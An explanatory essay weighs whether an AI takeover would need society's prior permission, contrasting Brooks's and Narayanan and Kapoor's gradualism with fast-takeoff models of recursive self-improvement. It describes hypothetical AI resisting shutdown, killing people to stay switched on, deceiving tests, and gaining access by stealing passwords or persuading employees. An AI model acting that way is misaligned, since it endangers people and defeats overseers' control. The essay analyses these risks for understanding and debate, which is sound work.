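# Would AI Need Society's Permission to Enslave or Destroy Humanity?

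## What the question asks

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain power over humanity against its will, by force, deception or both. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines coming to dominate people, through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some writers, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, raise the gradualist objection that machines could not take over unless society had first changed a great deal, and that people would notice the changes and adjust. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what "permission", "require" and "enslave or destroy" mean.

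The people who disagree about AI risk mostly want the same things. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Opposing sides rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from failures. One podcast's guests don't represent experts as a whole, but the same two disagreements underlie the question of permission.

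### Two motives

In one common version of the AI takeover story, the machine acts to protect its own existence. Self-preservation here means behaviour that keeps people from switching a system off or altering it, whether or not the system feels anything. The usual argument for expecting it is that many different goals share the same useful sub-goals, a claim that philosophers call instrumental convergence. Staying switched on is one of these sub-goals, since a machine that is off achieves nothing. Bostrom's example, as Kasirzadeh retells it, is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even though nobody gave it a survival instinct, it might kill people to stop them from turning it off, and then use their bodies as raw material. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that continued operation could be useful to a system, depending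 on its design and constraints, but not that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention.

The other motive is protective control, in which an AI told to protect human life treats that seemingly safe order as grounds for controlling people. Driving, drinking and war all kill people, so a system that counted only deaths would have a reason to take away people's choices about each of them. Isaac Asimov wrote stories around this idea, and Wiener warned in 1960 against giving machines purposes that differ from what people actually want. Protective control can also lead to self-preservation, because a machine that is off can't protect anyone. The likely outcomes of the two motives still differ, because a protector needs living people, while a system concerned only with its own survival might have no use for them.

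### What counts as permission

Permission here means anything society gives an AI system that widens what it can do. This includes legal authority, access to other systems, physical means and society's dependence on it. An AI system can have any one of these without the others.

An ordinary example of legal authority is the pilot Utah began in December 2025 with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The system then handles that class alone, but passes uncertain cases to a physician. Strictly, state and federal laws do not allow this. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill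 prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

Access to systems means accounts, passwords and connections. If someone gives an assistant program the login to their email, the program can read and send messages in their name without any change in the law. The extent of the access matters. A program with read-only rights to a database cannot alter it directly, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that its output may still influence a person or another system with wider rights.

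Physical means are the machines that software uses to move things. A self-driving taxi, for example, gives a program control of a heavy vehicle on a public street. A chatbot has no such machines of its own, so it has to act through people or other machines.

Dependence is reliance that makes a system disruptive to switch off. People often come to depend on a system without deciding to. Suppose a supermarket chain lets software order its stock, and over the years its human buyers retire and nobody replaces them. The chain still has the legal right to turn the software off, but if it did so on a Monday, the shelves would be half empty by the weekend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this dependence can develop. Once firms and workers expect machines to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill, and they may stop well before the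 machines can do the job.

It also matters who gives the permission. Utah's state government acted openly and met opposition. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, reported that the board wants the state to halt the pilot. The email login came from one user, and nobody else needed to know. A company that connects an AI model to its own servers is an intermediate case, because its choice may affect millions of customers without ever coming before a legislature. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people can choose whether to go through. They choose once when they invent the technology and again when they adopt it. But the image leaves out how many people have to choose. The gradualist objection is strongest when society at large must give permission,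 because that tends to happen slowly and visibly. It would be much less reassuring if a takeover needed only what one company or one careless user could grant.

### Three readings of "require"

The claim that a takeover would require social change can mean at least three things:

- On the strict reading, no takeover is possible without the changes, however able the machine.
- On the odds reading, a takeover without the changes is possible but very unlikely.
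- On the sequence reading, the changes would in practice come first, because governments, firms and users will have made them before any machine is able to take over.

The strict reading does not follow from the sequence reading, though it is easy to assume that it does. For twenty-five years after the first ascent of Everest in 1953, climbers relied on bottled oxygen to reach the summit. Their record was good evidence that the next successful party would carry it too, but did not show that bottled oxygen was necessary. In May 1978, Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler reached the summit without it.

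The same goes for AI. Suppose every large country hands its power grid to AI systems, and a takeover follows five years later. The sequence reading would be right, because the handover came first. But this wouldn't show that the takeover needed the handover. That depends on what the AI systems could have done without controlling the grids.

Different evidence therefore bears on each reading. A single workable route to takeover that uses none of the permissions would refute the strict reading. The odds reading is compatible with such routes, but its defenders have to show that they are very hard to follow. The sequence reading is a forecast of how fast machines will gain ability and how fast people will give them permission. Even if that forecast is right, it is reassuring only if the changes are slow enough, and look alarming enough, for people to respond.

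### Enslavement, extinction and loss of influence

"Enslave or destroy" covers outcomes that differ in who survives and in what a machine would need to bring them about.

Extinction is the narrowest outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. They think anyone who predicts extinction needs a separate argument for why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, because people live scattered across the planet, some depend little on modern infrastructure, and survivors adapt. They distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse, in which people live on but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation.

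Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to win it back. This can happen even if populations remain large, healthy and even wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They call disempowerment relative when people keep considerable wealth but steadily lose their share of economic influence, and absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that looks rich. Gradual disempowerment happens step by step, as institutions rely more and more on AI, without any AI seizing power.

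Enslavement is best understood as disempowerment by compulsion. People remain alive, and an AI decides what they may do and enforces the decision.

These outcomes probably need different kinds of permission. An AI that ruled living people would have to feed them, watch them, give them orders and punish refusal indefinitely. That takes lasting institutions, staffed either by people who cooperate or by machines that somebody has built in large numbers. An AI that set out to destroy humanity would need no courts or food supply and might need to succeed only once, but it would still have to reach everybody. If its motive was self-preservation, it would also need to keep its power supply and repairs going after the people who did that work were dead. The gradualist objection therefore looks stronger against enslavement than against extinction, though how much stronger depends on the AI's abilities.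 The objection applies differently to gradual disempowerment, because there people would lose influence by giving permission. A long series of social changes would be that loss already under way, and it would serve as a warning only if people recognised it as one.

### Takeoff, and sudden or accumulating harm

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human review, compares two measures of its speed. Bostrom counts clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI: minutes to days is fast, months to years is moderate, and decades to centuries is slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over some four-year period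 before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than anything in ordinary economic experience. For most purposes, it is enough to call a takeoff fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years or decades.

Speed matters because people and institutions do not speed up along with the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which all the technological change from 1925 to 2025 still happens, but every human is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each new development, feel more pressure to act quickly, and be more likely to make a serious mistake.

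Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, governments and daily life after its invention, is separate from growth in ability. Sarma and colleagues stress that the two can move at different speeds. Ability might grow quickly inside laboratories while the wider economy hardly changes, and outsiders would see little of what was happening. The sequence reading could then fail, because a machine might become able to take over before society had given it many permissions. If ability instead grows slowly and adoption is quick, society gives permissions early to systems that are not yet very capable, and may find those permissions hard to take back once better systems inherit them.

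The catastrophe could also be sudden or gradual. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who understands an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". She calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which abrupt, large-scale events lead to extinction or to a decline from which humanity cannot recover. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, security failures and economic shocks, build up and weaken society's resilience until an event that a healthier society could have absorbed triggers an irreversible collapse.

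The shape of the harm and the speed of takeoff are easy to confuse. A slow takeoff could still end in one decisive afternoon, if systems that people had trusted for twenty years turned on them together. Nor does harm that accumulates have to end in a crash. Sienicki and Sienicki make room for this with a small piece of probability. Let *E* be any of the permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment) and let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Then

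*P*(*E*) = *P*(*E* and *C*) + *P*(*E* and not *C*).

Ord's decisive event falls under the term with *C*, as does the collapse at the end of Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms. Gradual disempowerment can fall under the term without *C*, where human influence gradually declines and no disaster ever happens. Dropping that term, they note, requires explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. This matters for permission because showing that an AI could never win a sudden fight reduces only part of the sum.

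There are three competing views of how society's permission relates to the danger from AI. Gradualists think an AI catastrophe would require large social and institutional changes first, which would give people time to notice and adjust. Those who expect a fast takeoff respond that AI could become too capable for humans to control within days or months, before such changes happened or anyone could adjust. Others, including Kulveit and colleagues, expect society to make the changes itself, for ordinary competitive reasons, and to lose control by doing so.

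## The case that society would have to change first

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, made the gradualist objection in 2017. Brooks's *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, which MIT Technology Review published in an adapted version, lists mistakes people make about technology. One is to imagine the future as Hollywood does, with the world exactly as it is today except for one new thing. In the film *Bicentennial Man*, for example, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper.

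Brooks thinks people who predict AI killing everyone make the same mistake. He argues that by the time anyone could build such a machine, the world will have changed a great deal and people will have long experience with lesser machines. Arrogant and unpleasant machines would come first, then annoying ones, then grumpy ones, and only long afterwards any that wanted to get rid of humanity. Along the way, people would adjust the machines and the surroundings they work in. He allows that there might be challenges, but writes that "they will not be sudden and unexpected".

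This is a claim about the order of events, so it belongs to the sequence reading of "require". Brooks says that a hostile superintelligence would never appear in the world of 2017, not that it would have been harmless there. He also assumes, in his joke about grumpy machines, that bad dispositions show early, in machines too weak to do much damage. If a fault stays hidden, or appears only in more capable machines, people will learn less from the weaker ones than he supposes.

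### How slowly equipment changes

Brooks's evidence is mostly about how long physical equipment lasts. The US Air Force introduced the B-52H bomber in 1961 and, when he wrote, expected to fly it until at least 2040. Factories, including new ones, run on programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that date from 1968. Technicians still program them as though they were networks of electromechanical relays. Changing how a factory's controls work usually takes weeks of work by consultants, and then teams of tradespeople to rewire the place. One large manufacturer of this equipment told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

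This is good evidence about physical means. An outside program would struggle to take over such a factory, because the control cables run from point to point and aren't part of an open network. The evidence is weaker for software. Brooks himself notes that web companies release new features almost hourly, since deploying more code costs them next to nothing. Once a firm has connected an AI model to its systems, a more capable model can replace it in an update and use the same connections.

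Some of what he wrote in 2017 about AI's abilities no longer holds. He described programs that could label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park, but had "no chance" of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee or whether a three-month-old can play. General-purpose models now answer such questions easily. He also called AI systems "incredibly narrow" and thought that each new problem needed its own training data and custom learning structure. A single language model now translates, writes code and discusses photographs. He also warned against assuming that a machine that does one task well has all the abilities of a person who does it, and that warning holds up better. The outdated remarks don't refute his argument about the order of events, but they suggest that people may have less time to learn from the weaker machines than he expected.

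### What Brooks thinks now

Brooks still thinks new technology spreads slowly. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he separates the pace of research, of hype, of deployment at scale and of change to the whole economy. He writes that software typically takes twenty years or more to scale up, because firms wait to see how it works for others or don't want to change how they do business. Technologies that reshaped the world economy took over fifty years of continuous deployment. He first heard a talk about a self-driving car in 1987, and driverless taxis are still a small share of the cars in San Francisco. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, someone, evidently Brooks, replied that this was the familiar mistake of thinking that this time is different. But his timings measure mass adoption, so they would settle the matter only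 if a takeover needed mass adoption too.

His annual review of his own forecasts, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), is more mixed. He takes credit for predicting in 2018 that a new "next big thing" in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, but admits that he had no idea it would be large language models. He reports real progress in coding assistants. He expects language models to need a lot of surrounding machinery to keep them "boxed in", and says that for most applications nobody has invented it yet. In 2017 he had assumed that people would adjust the machines, and by his account this is an adjustment they still have to make.

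He was also surprised by how quickly the use of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, a complex piece of hardware, spread. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. SpaceX was the customer for about half of those launches, so it did not have to wait for others to adopt the rocket. An AI company that uses its own models on its own computers similarly does not have to wait for others to adopt them.

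Brooks's account of a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 also supports his argument only in part. Driverless taxis from Google-owned Waymo stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions across the city. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that these requests had piled up. Brooks thinks this shows how much hidden human help the cars need. Waymo responded by updating the whole fleet so that the cars would proceed "more decisively", which he reads as removing the human check. People did adjust after the failure, as he argues they would, but they did so by giving the cars more authority.

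Brooks remains most doubtful about robots' physical abilities and self-awareness. In July 2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around just about any American home. He has some relevant experience, since one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into people's houses. He still predicts that no robot will have any real idea of its own existence before 2050. If he is right, no machine will fear death before then, but one could still act to preserve itself, because that may not require any idea of its own existence.

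### Robots, jobs and liability

Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, describes a similar gradual change in terms of law and ethics. He writes about moral agency, the capacity to make moral choices and answer for them, rather than takeover, and mentions robots fighting their owners only in a footnote on the roboticist Hans Moravec. But gradualists can use his account of how machines come to hold responsible positions.

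Asaro thinks of moral agency as a continuum. It starts with amoral tools such as guns and cars, which only extend what their users do. Robots whose decisions matter morally come next, even if they decide no better than a roll of the dice would. Robots that apply ethical rules their designers built in are further along, followed by robots that learn new ones. Full moral agents are at the far end, and might need consciousness or the ability to fear death. Society already treats some people, such as children, as partial moral agents. Children cannot sign contracts, and the law does not hold them fully responsible for what they do.

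Asaro expects robots to "move slowly into jobs in which their actions have moral implications". A hospital robot might start by handing out medicines on a first come, first served basis. If drugs run short during an epidemic, the hospital may want it to weigh one patient's need against another's, which is a question of justice. Somebody is answerable at every stage. A manufacturer may have to pay damages for a badly designed product, and the designers of an automated car take over responsibility that used to belong to the driver. Asaro prefers to start from legal liability rather than moral theory, partly because courts already deal with corporations, which, like robots, are not people.

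The gradualist expects permission to come slowly, partly because of liability. Anyone who gives a robot a responsible job may have to pay for its mistakes, which is a reason to hold back. Asaro worried that this restraint could fail if people tried to escape blame by calling robots moral agents too early. He also saw strong pressure to automate warfare. The technology of 2006 could already have made many weapons fully autonomous, but armies were deliberately keeping a person in charge of what to fire at and when. He expected that as the systems grew more complex, there would be more pressure to let them manage that complexity on their own.

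### AI as normal technology

The most developed version of the gradualist case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They clarified it that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people kept control of them. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely.

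They begin by separating three stages that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion comes last, and may require firms, norms and laws to change. Each stage has its own speed limits. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours, by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took over two decades because safety limited how much each round of road testing could expand on the last. The gains from electricity took even longer. They barely showed in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners first had to reorganize their factories around production lines.

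Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a clue that couldn't help a doctor who hadn't yet spotted the condition. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious about the next tool. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a sudden technical advance need not make AI suddenly more dangerous, because its benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it.

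Next they separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They say the fear of losing control rests on a chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power lets them escape control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can break the first link, so they focus on alignment, which means making sure that even a very powerful system would not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor want to break the first link by keeping capable systems from gaining that much power.

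To do this, they place the limits outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely on email filters and secure browsers to stop the fraud. Similar safeguards can restrain an AI system that acts against its user's wishes. An organisation can give it only the access its task needs, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set threshold. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would start approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. They argue that an AI cannot overcome outside limits simply by improving its own design. A system that doubled its ability would still lack the password to a hospital's records. It might be able to steal the password more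 easily, but the hospital could have used its own AI to find and fix the weak points first.

Institutions therefore decide how much power AI gets, and they have reasons to limit it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. The same reasoning applies to AI that controls people in order to protect them. If a system locked the doors of a care home because it had been told to "keep the residents safe", people would notice the fault while someone could still open the doors. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that careless companies do worse in the market. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more cautious.

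These tests work only if a system behaves the same way whether the stakes are low or high. A system with a reason to keep itself running would also have a reason to pass, and researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this but call it "a mere engineering problem", since developers can test for deception and examine a model's internals. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. "Speculative" describes how much people know about the risk, so the label doesn't show that the risk is small.

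### The argument in numbered form

Brooks, Asaro, and Narayanan and Kapoor supply different parts of the gradualist objection. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. To enslave or destroy humanity, an AI system would need power over the world around it, and capability alone is not power.
2. AI systems do not gain power just by becoming more capable. People have to grant it, through authority, access, physical means or dependence.
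3. People grant power slowly and visibly, beginning with tasks where mistakes cost little.
4. Weaker systems therefore come first, and their faults show while people can still correct them.
5. People respond by changing the machines, the rules and the surroundings, or by refusing to grant more power.
6. So a system that is both able and disposed to take over is very unlikely to reach a position from which it could.

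The argument depends most on premises 2 and 3. If a capable system can take power that nobody offered, by stealing passwords or deceiving people, then careful institutions may have no chance to refuse. If people grant power quickly or out of sight, there may be little to notice before it is too late. The conclusion is worded as "very unlikely", so this is the odds reading. The strict reading, on which a takeover without permission is impossible, would require premise 2 to hold without exception, but Narayanan and Kapoor claim only to describe what they see as the median outcome.

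The evidence that people grant AI power slowly is strongest where regulators or heavy equipment are obstacles, and patchier elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because it involves classified capabilities, so their argument does not cover the area where Asaro saw strong pressure to automate and where the public can see least. They also give a civilian counterexample, in which social media companies raced to rely on recommendation algorithms, researchers could not easily tie particular harms to particular products, and regulators were slow to act. Legal barriers last only as long as officials maintain them. Utah, for example, waived its rules so that an AI could renew prescriptions.

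### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked both of these premises in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Much of his case depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If that produced AI far cleverer than people, the outside limits might not hold.

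In the guide, they answer that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside its design. In 2025 they also thought that the field was nowhere near self-improvement, but they say their argument does not depend on that. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement. By their own reasoning, then, anyone who expects self-improvement soon has reason to trust the thesis less. They don't regard their disagreement with the *AI 2027* team as unbridgeable, and were preparing a joint statement with them on points of agreement.

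Alexander also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. He replied that humans evolved on the savannah, so there is no reason to expect them to be the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had meant humans with their tools, including AI, because those tools are what make people powerful. Better AI therefore often improves both sides of the comparison. That argument is convincing for a team of forecasters with software. It is less reassuring about persuasion, because the target may be one tired employee with no AI to consult, and a system that could persuade such people could collect permissions one at a time.

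In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may explain its readership but doesn't show that it is wrong. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish objects more specifically that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will speed up diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this. They wrote that the rivalry in 2025 was over building models, and they saw no matching rush to adopt them carelessly. They also expected the harm from unsafe adoption to fall mainly on the country that allowed it. Nuclear weapons led to an arms race, but nuclear power did not, and accidents at nuclear plants provoked a local backlash. That comparison works for accidents, but it would not work for a system that could spread beyond the country that first released it.

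A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, objects to the word "normal". When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to mental work, and the post asks what will be left for them once machines replace brain power too. The guide concedes that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. As for work, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of it to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They admit that firms will always be tempted to cut this oversight for efficiency, but think the resulting accidents will hold them back.

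The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but not their account of safety. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the two had always rested on different arguments. They expect gradual effects on jobs because diffusion is slow. They have other reasons for expecting society to survive misuse, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption" to do harm. They are writing about human attackers, but if a criminal with an AI model can skip the slow process, it is hard to see why an AI system acting on its own would have to wait for it. Premise 3 would then give much less protection.

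They rely instead on resilience to counter misuse, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, laboratories that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, and experts can use AI to look for weaknesses in hospital and power grid computers before attackers do. They prefer this to restricting who may have advanced AI, which they think would gain a few months at most because rivals soon match the leading models. They had already said in the 2025 essay that the same defences would protect against misaligned AI.

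They admit that governments have been bad at building these defences. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe the US federal government as sclerotic. This weakens premise 5, because the slowness that keeps institutions from handing power to AI also keeps them from preparing for it. Their example of a barrier to adoption is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay does. That slowness is reassuring if the worry is that somebody will put an AI in charge of the planes next year, but much less reassuring if somebody has to secure the system against an AI by then.

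## The case that a fast takeoff leaves no time to adjust

Adjusting to a dangerous AI system takes time, because somebody has to notice a fault, find its cause and persuade a company or a legislature to act. Writers who expect a fast takeoff doubt that people would have this time, because AI systems could take over the work of improving AI and then improve it faster than outsiders could follow.

### From Good to Forethought

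The mathematician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

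This shows that improvement could feed on itself, but not that it would speed up. Each advance might be so much harder to find than the last that even better designers would make smaller and smaller gains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how much extra thinking ability a system would gain from the thinking it put into improving itself. Part of his evidence came from human evolution. Over a few million years, our ancestors' brains grew severalfold and their abilities grew enormously, although each gain did not require exponentially more natural selection. Yudkowsky inferred that the returns on improving intelligence do not fall sharply near the human level.

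Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) put the same question as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent on making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power grows with its ability, so takeoff is slow only if recalcitrance also rises quickly. Bostrom thought that in a fast takeoff, the outcome might be settled before people noticed anything unusual.

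In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares rely less on an intelligence explosion, which they treat as one way to reach superhuman AI rather than a necessary step. They worry mainly that engineers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and then have to get the first sufficiently powerful one right.

The most detailed recent attempt to measure the feedback loop is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought asks what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed the same. Any further progress would have to come from software, which here includes training methods, data, model design and the programs built around the models.

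A software-only intelligence explosion matters most for the question of permission. To get more chips, a company needs factories, suppliers and electricity, but it can let its AI rewrite training code on computers it already owns without anyone else's agreement. The explosion would still depend on permission, but a single company could give it, and the public might not hear about it.

### A simple model of the loop

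Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained it can then run many copies. Forethought estimated that the computers used to train a leading model in early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do all of AI research might be slow. If it needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

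Such a workforce would soon grow large if past trends held. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that each year the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. Together these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by about 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

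More researchers do not guarantee accelerating progress, because the easy discoveries come first. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) weigh the added effort against the growing difficulty using a number, *r*. It is how many times software doubles in quality when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Two hundred people working for a year add twice as much to that total as one hundred. Quality has doubled when the improvement is worth as much as being able to run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers.

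The rest follows in three steps:

1. To double software quality, total research effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before.
2. AI does all the research, so after each doubling the workforce gets through twice as much work in a month.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

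Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If *r* is 2, the next needs about 1.41 times as much work from a workforce twice as productive, so it takes about 0.71 times as long, or a little over four months. The one after takes three months. Each doubling is about 29 per cent shorter than the last, and even an endless series of them would add up to only about 20 months. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, and progress keeps slowing down. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and the time they take depends heavily on *r*:

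| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | nearly 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | just over 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | just under 20 months |

Forethought believed that AI software was doubling in efficiency roughly every six months in early 2025, when people still did most of the research. It guessed that a large AI workforce might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 2, the whole series of doublings would take less than three and a half months.

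Fixed hardware can do only so much, so *r* must eventually fall below 1 and growth must slow. Forethought sees no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability, since humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest possible.

### What value does *r* have?

Researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the effort behind it. Forethought makes a rough estimate for computer science as a whole. The typical class of algorithm became about 28 per cent more efficient each year, while programming jobs and computing degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. That makes *r* about 4, although Forethought warns readers to be especially skeptical of this figure.

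Davidson and colleagues report values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. These values measure only efficiency, meaning how little computing power a program needs to do something that earlier programs could already do. The estimate rises when new abilities are included and falls when the shortage of computing power for experiments is taken into account. They cite a best guess of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about fifteen months at the top of that range and roughly nine thousand years at the bottom.

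This range is too wide to settle much. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone would produce accelerating progress at about 50 per cent. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that flawed data and models are the main reason experts disagree so much. In the model, an explosion needs no sudden leap in technology, because ordinary improvements would be enough if *r* stayed above 1. But nobody has measured *r* well enough to say that it will.

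### Experiments, hardware and data

The model includes only the thinking part of research. Researchers also test ideas, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many tests they can run at once. The historical estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress that the model attributes to researchers may have come from new chips. Each increase in the scale of hardware may also have made a new set of easy discoveries possible, and these would stop if hardware stopped growing.

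Forethought thinks AI researchers could get round part of this problem. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for instance, accurately predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. A large AI workforce could also catch bugs before an experiment ran and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Even so, Forethought lowers its estimate of *r* from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware.

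Training the most powerful models also takes months, and doublings can't come days apart if each one has to wait for a two-month training run. But a company could use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. If training became thirty times more efficient, the company could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

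Hardware would probably improve too, so the model, which holds it fixed, understates the likely acceleration. Davidson and colleagues describe two more feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and in which AI and robots build more of them. They think the chip-design loop has about a 65 per cent chance of producing acceleration by itself, the chip-building loop about 80 per cent, and all three loops together about 90 per cent. The two hardware loops would be easier to see than software progress, which can happen inside one building. Robots and chip factories take up land and power, which brings back many of the delays that gradualists describe.

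Data is harder to include in the model. AI can check its own answers in chess or mathematics, but it can't learn how patients respond to a new drug just by thinking longer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the shortage of real-world data to hold back self-improvement. If they are right, AI might get much better at writing code without getting much better at running a company or carrying out a coup.

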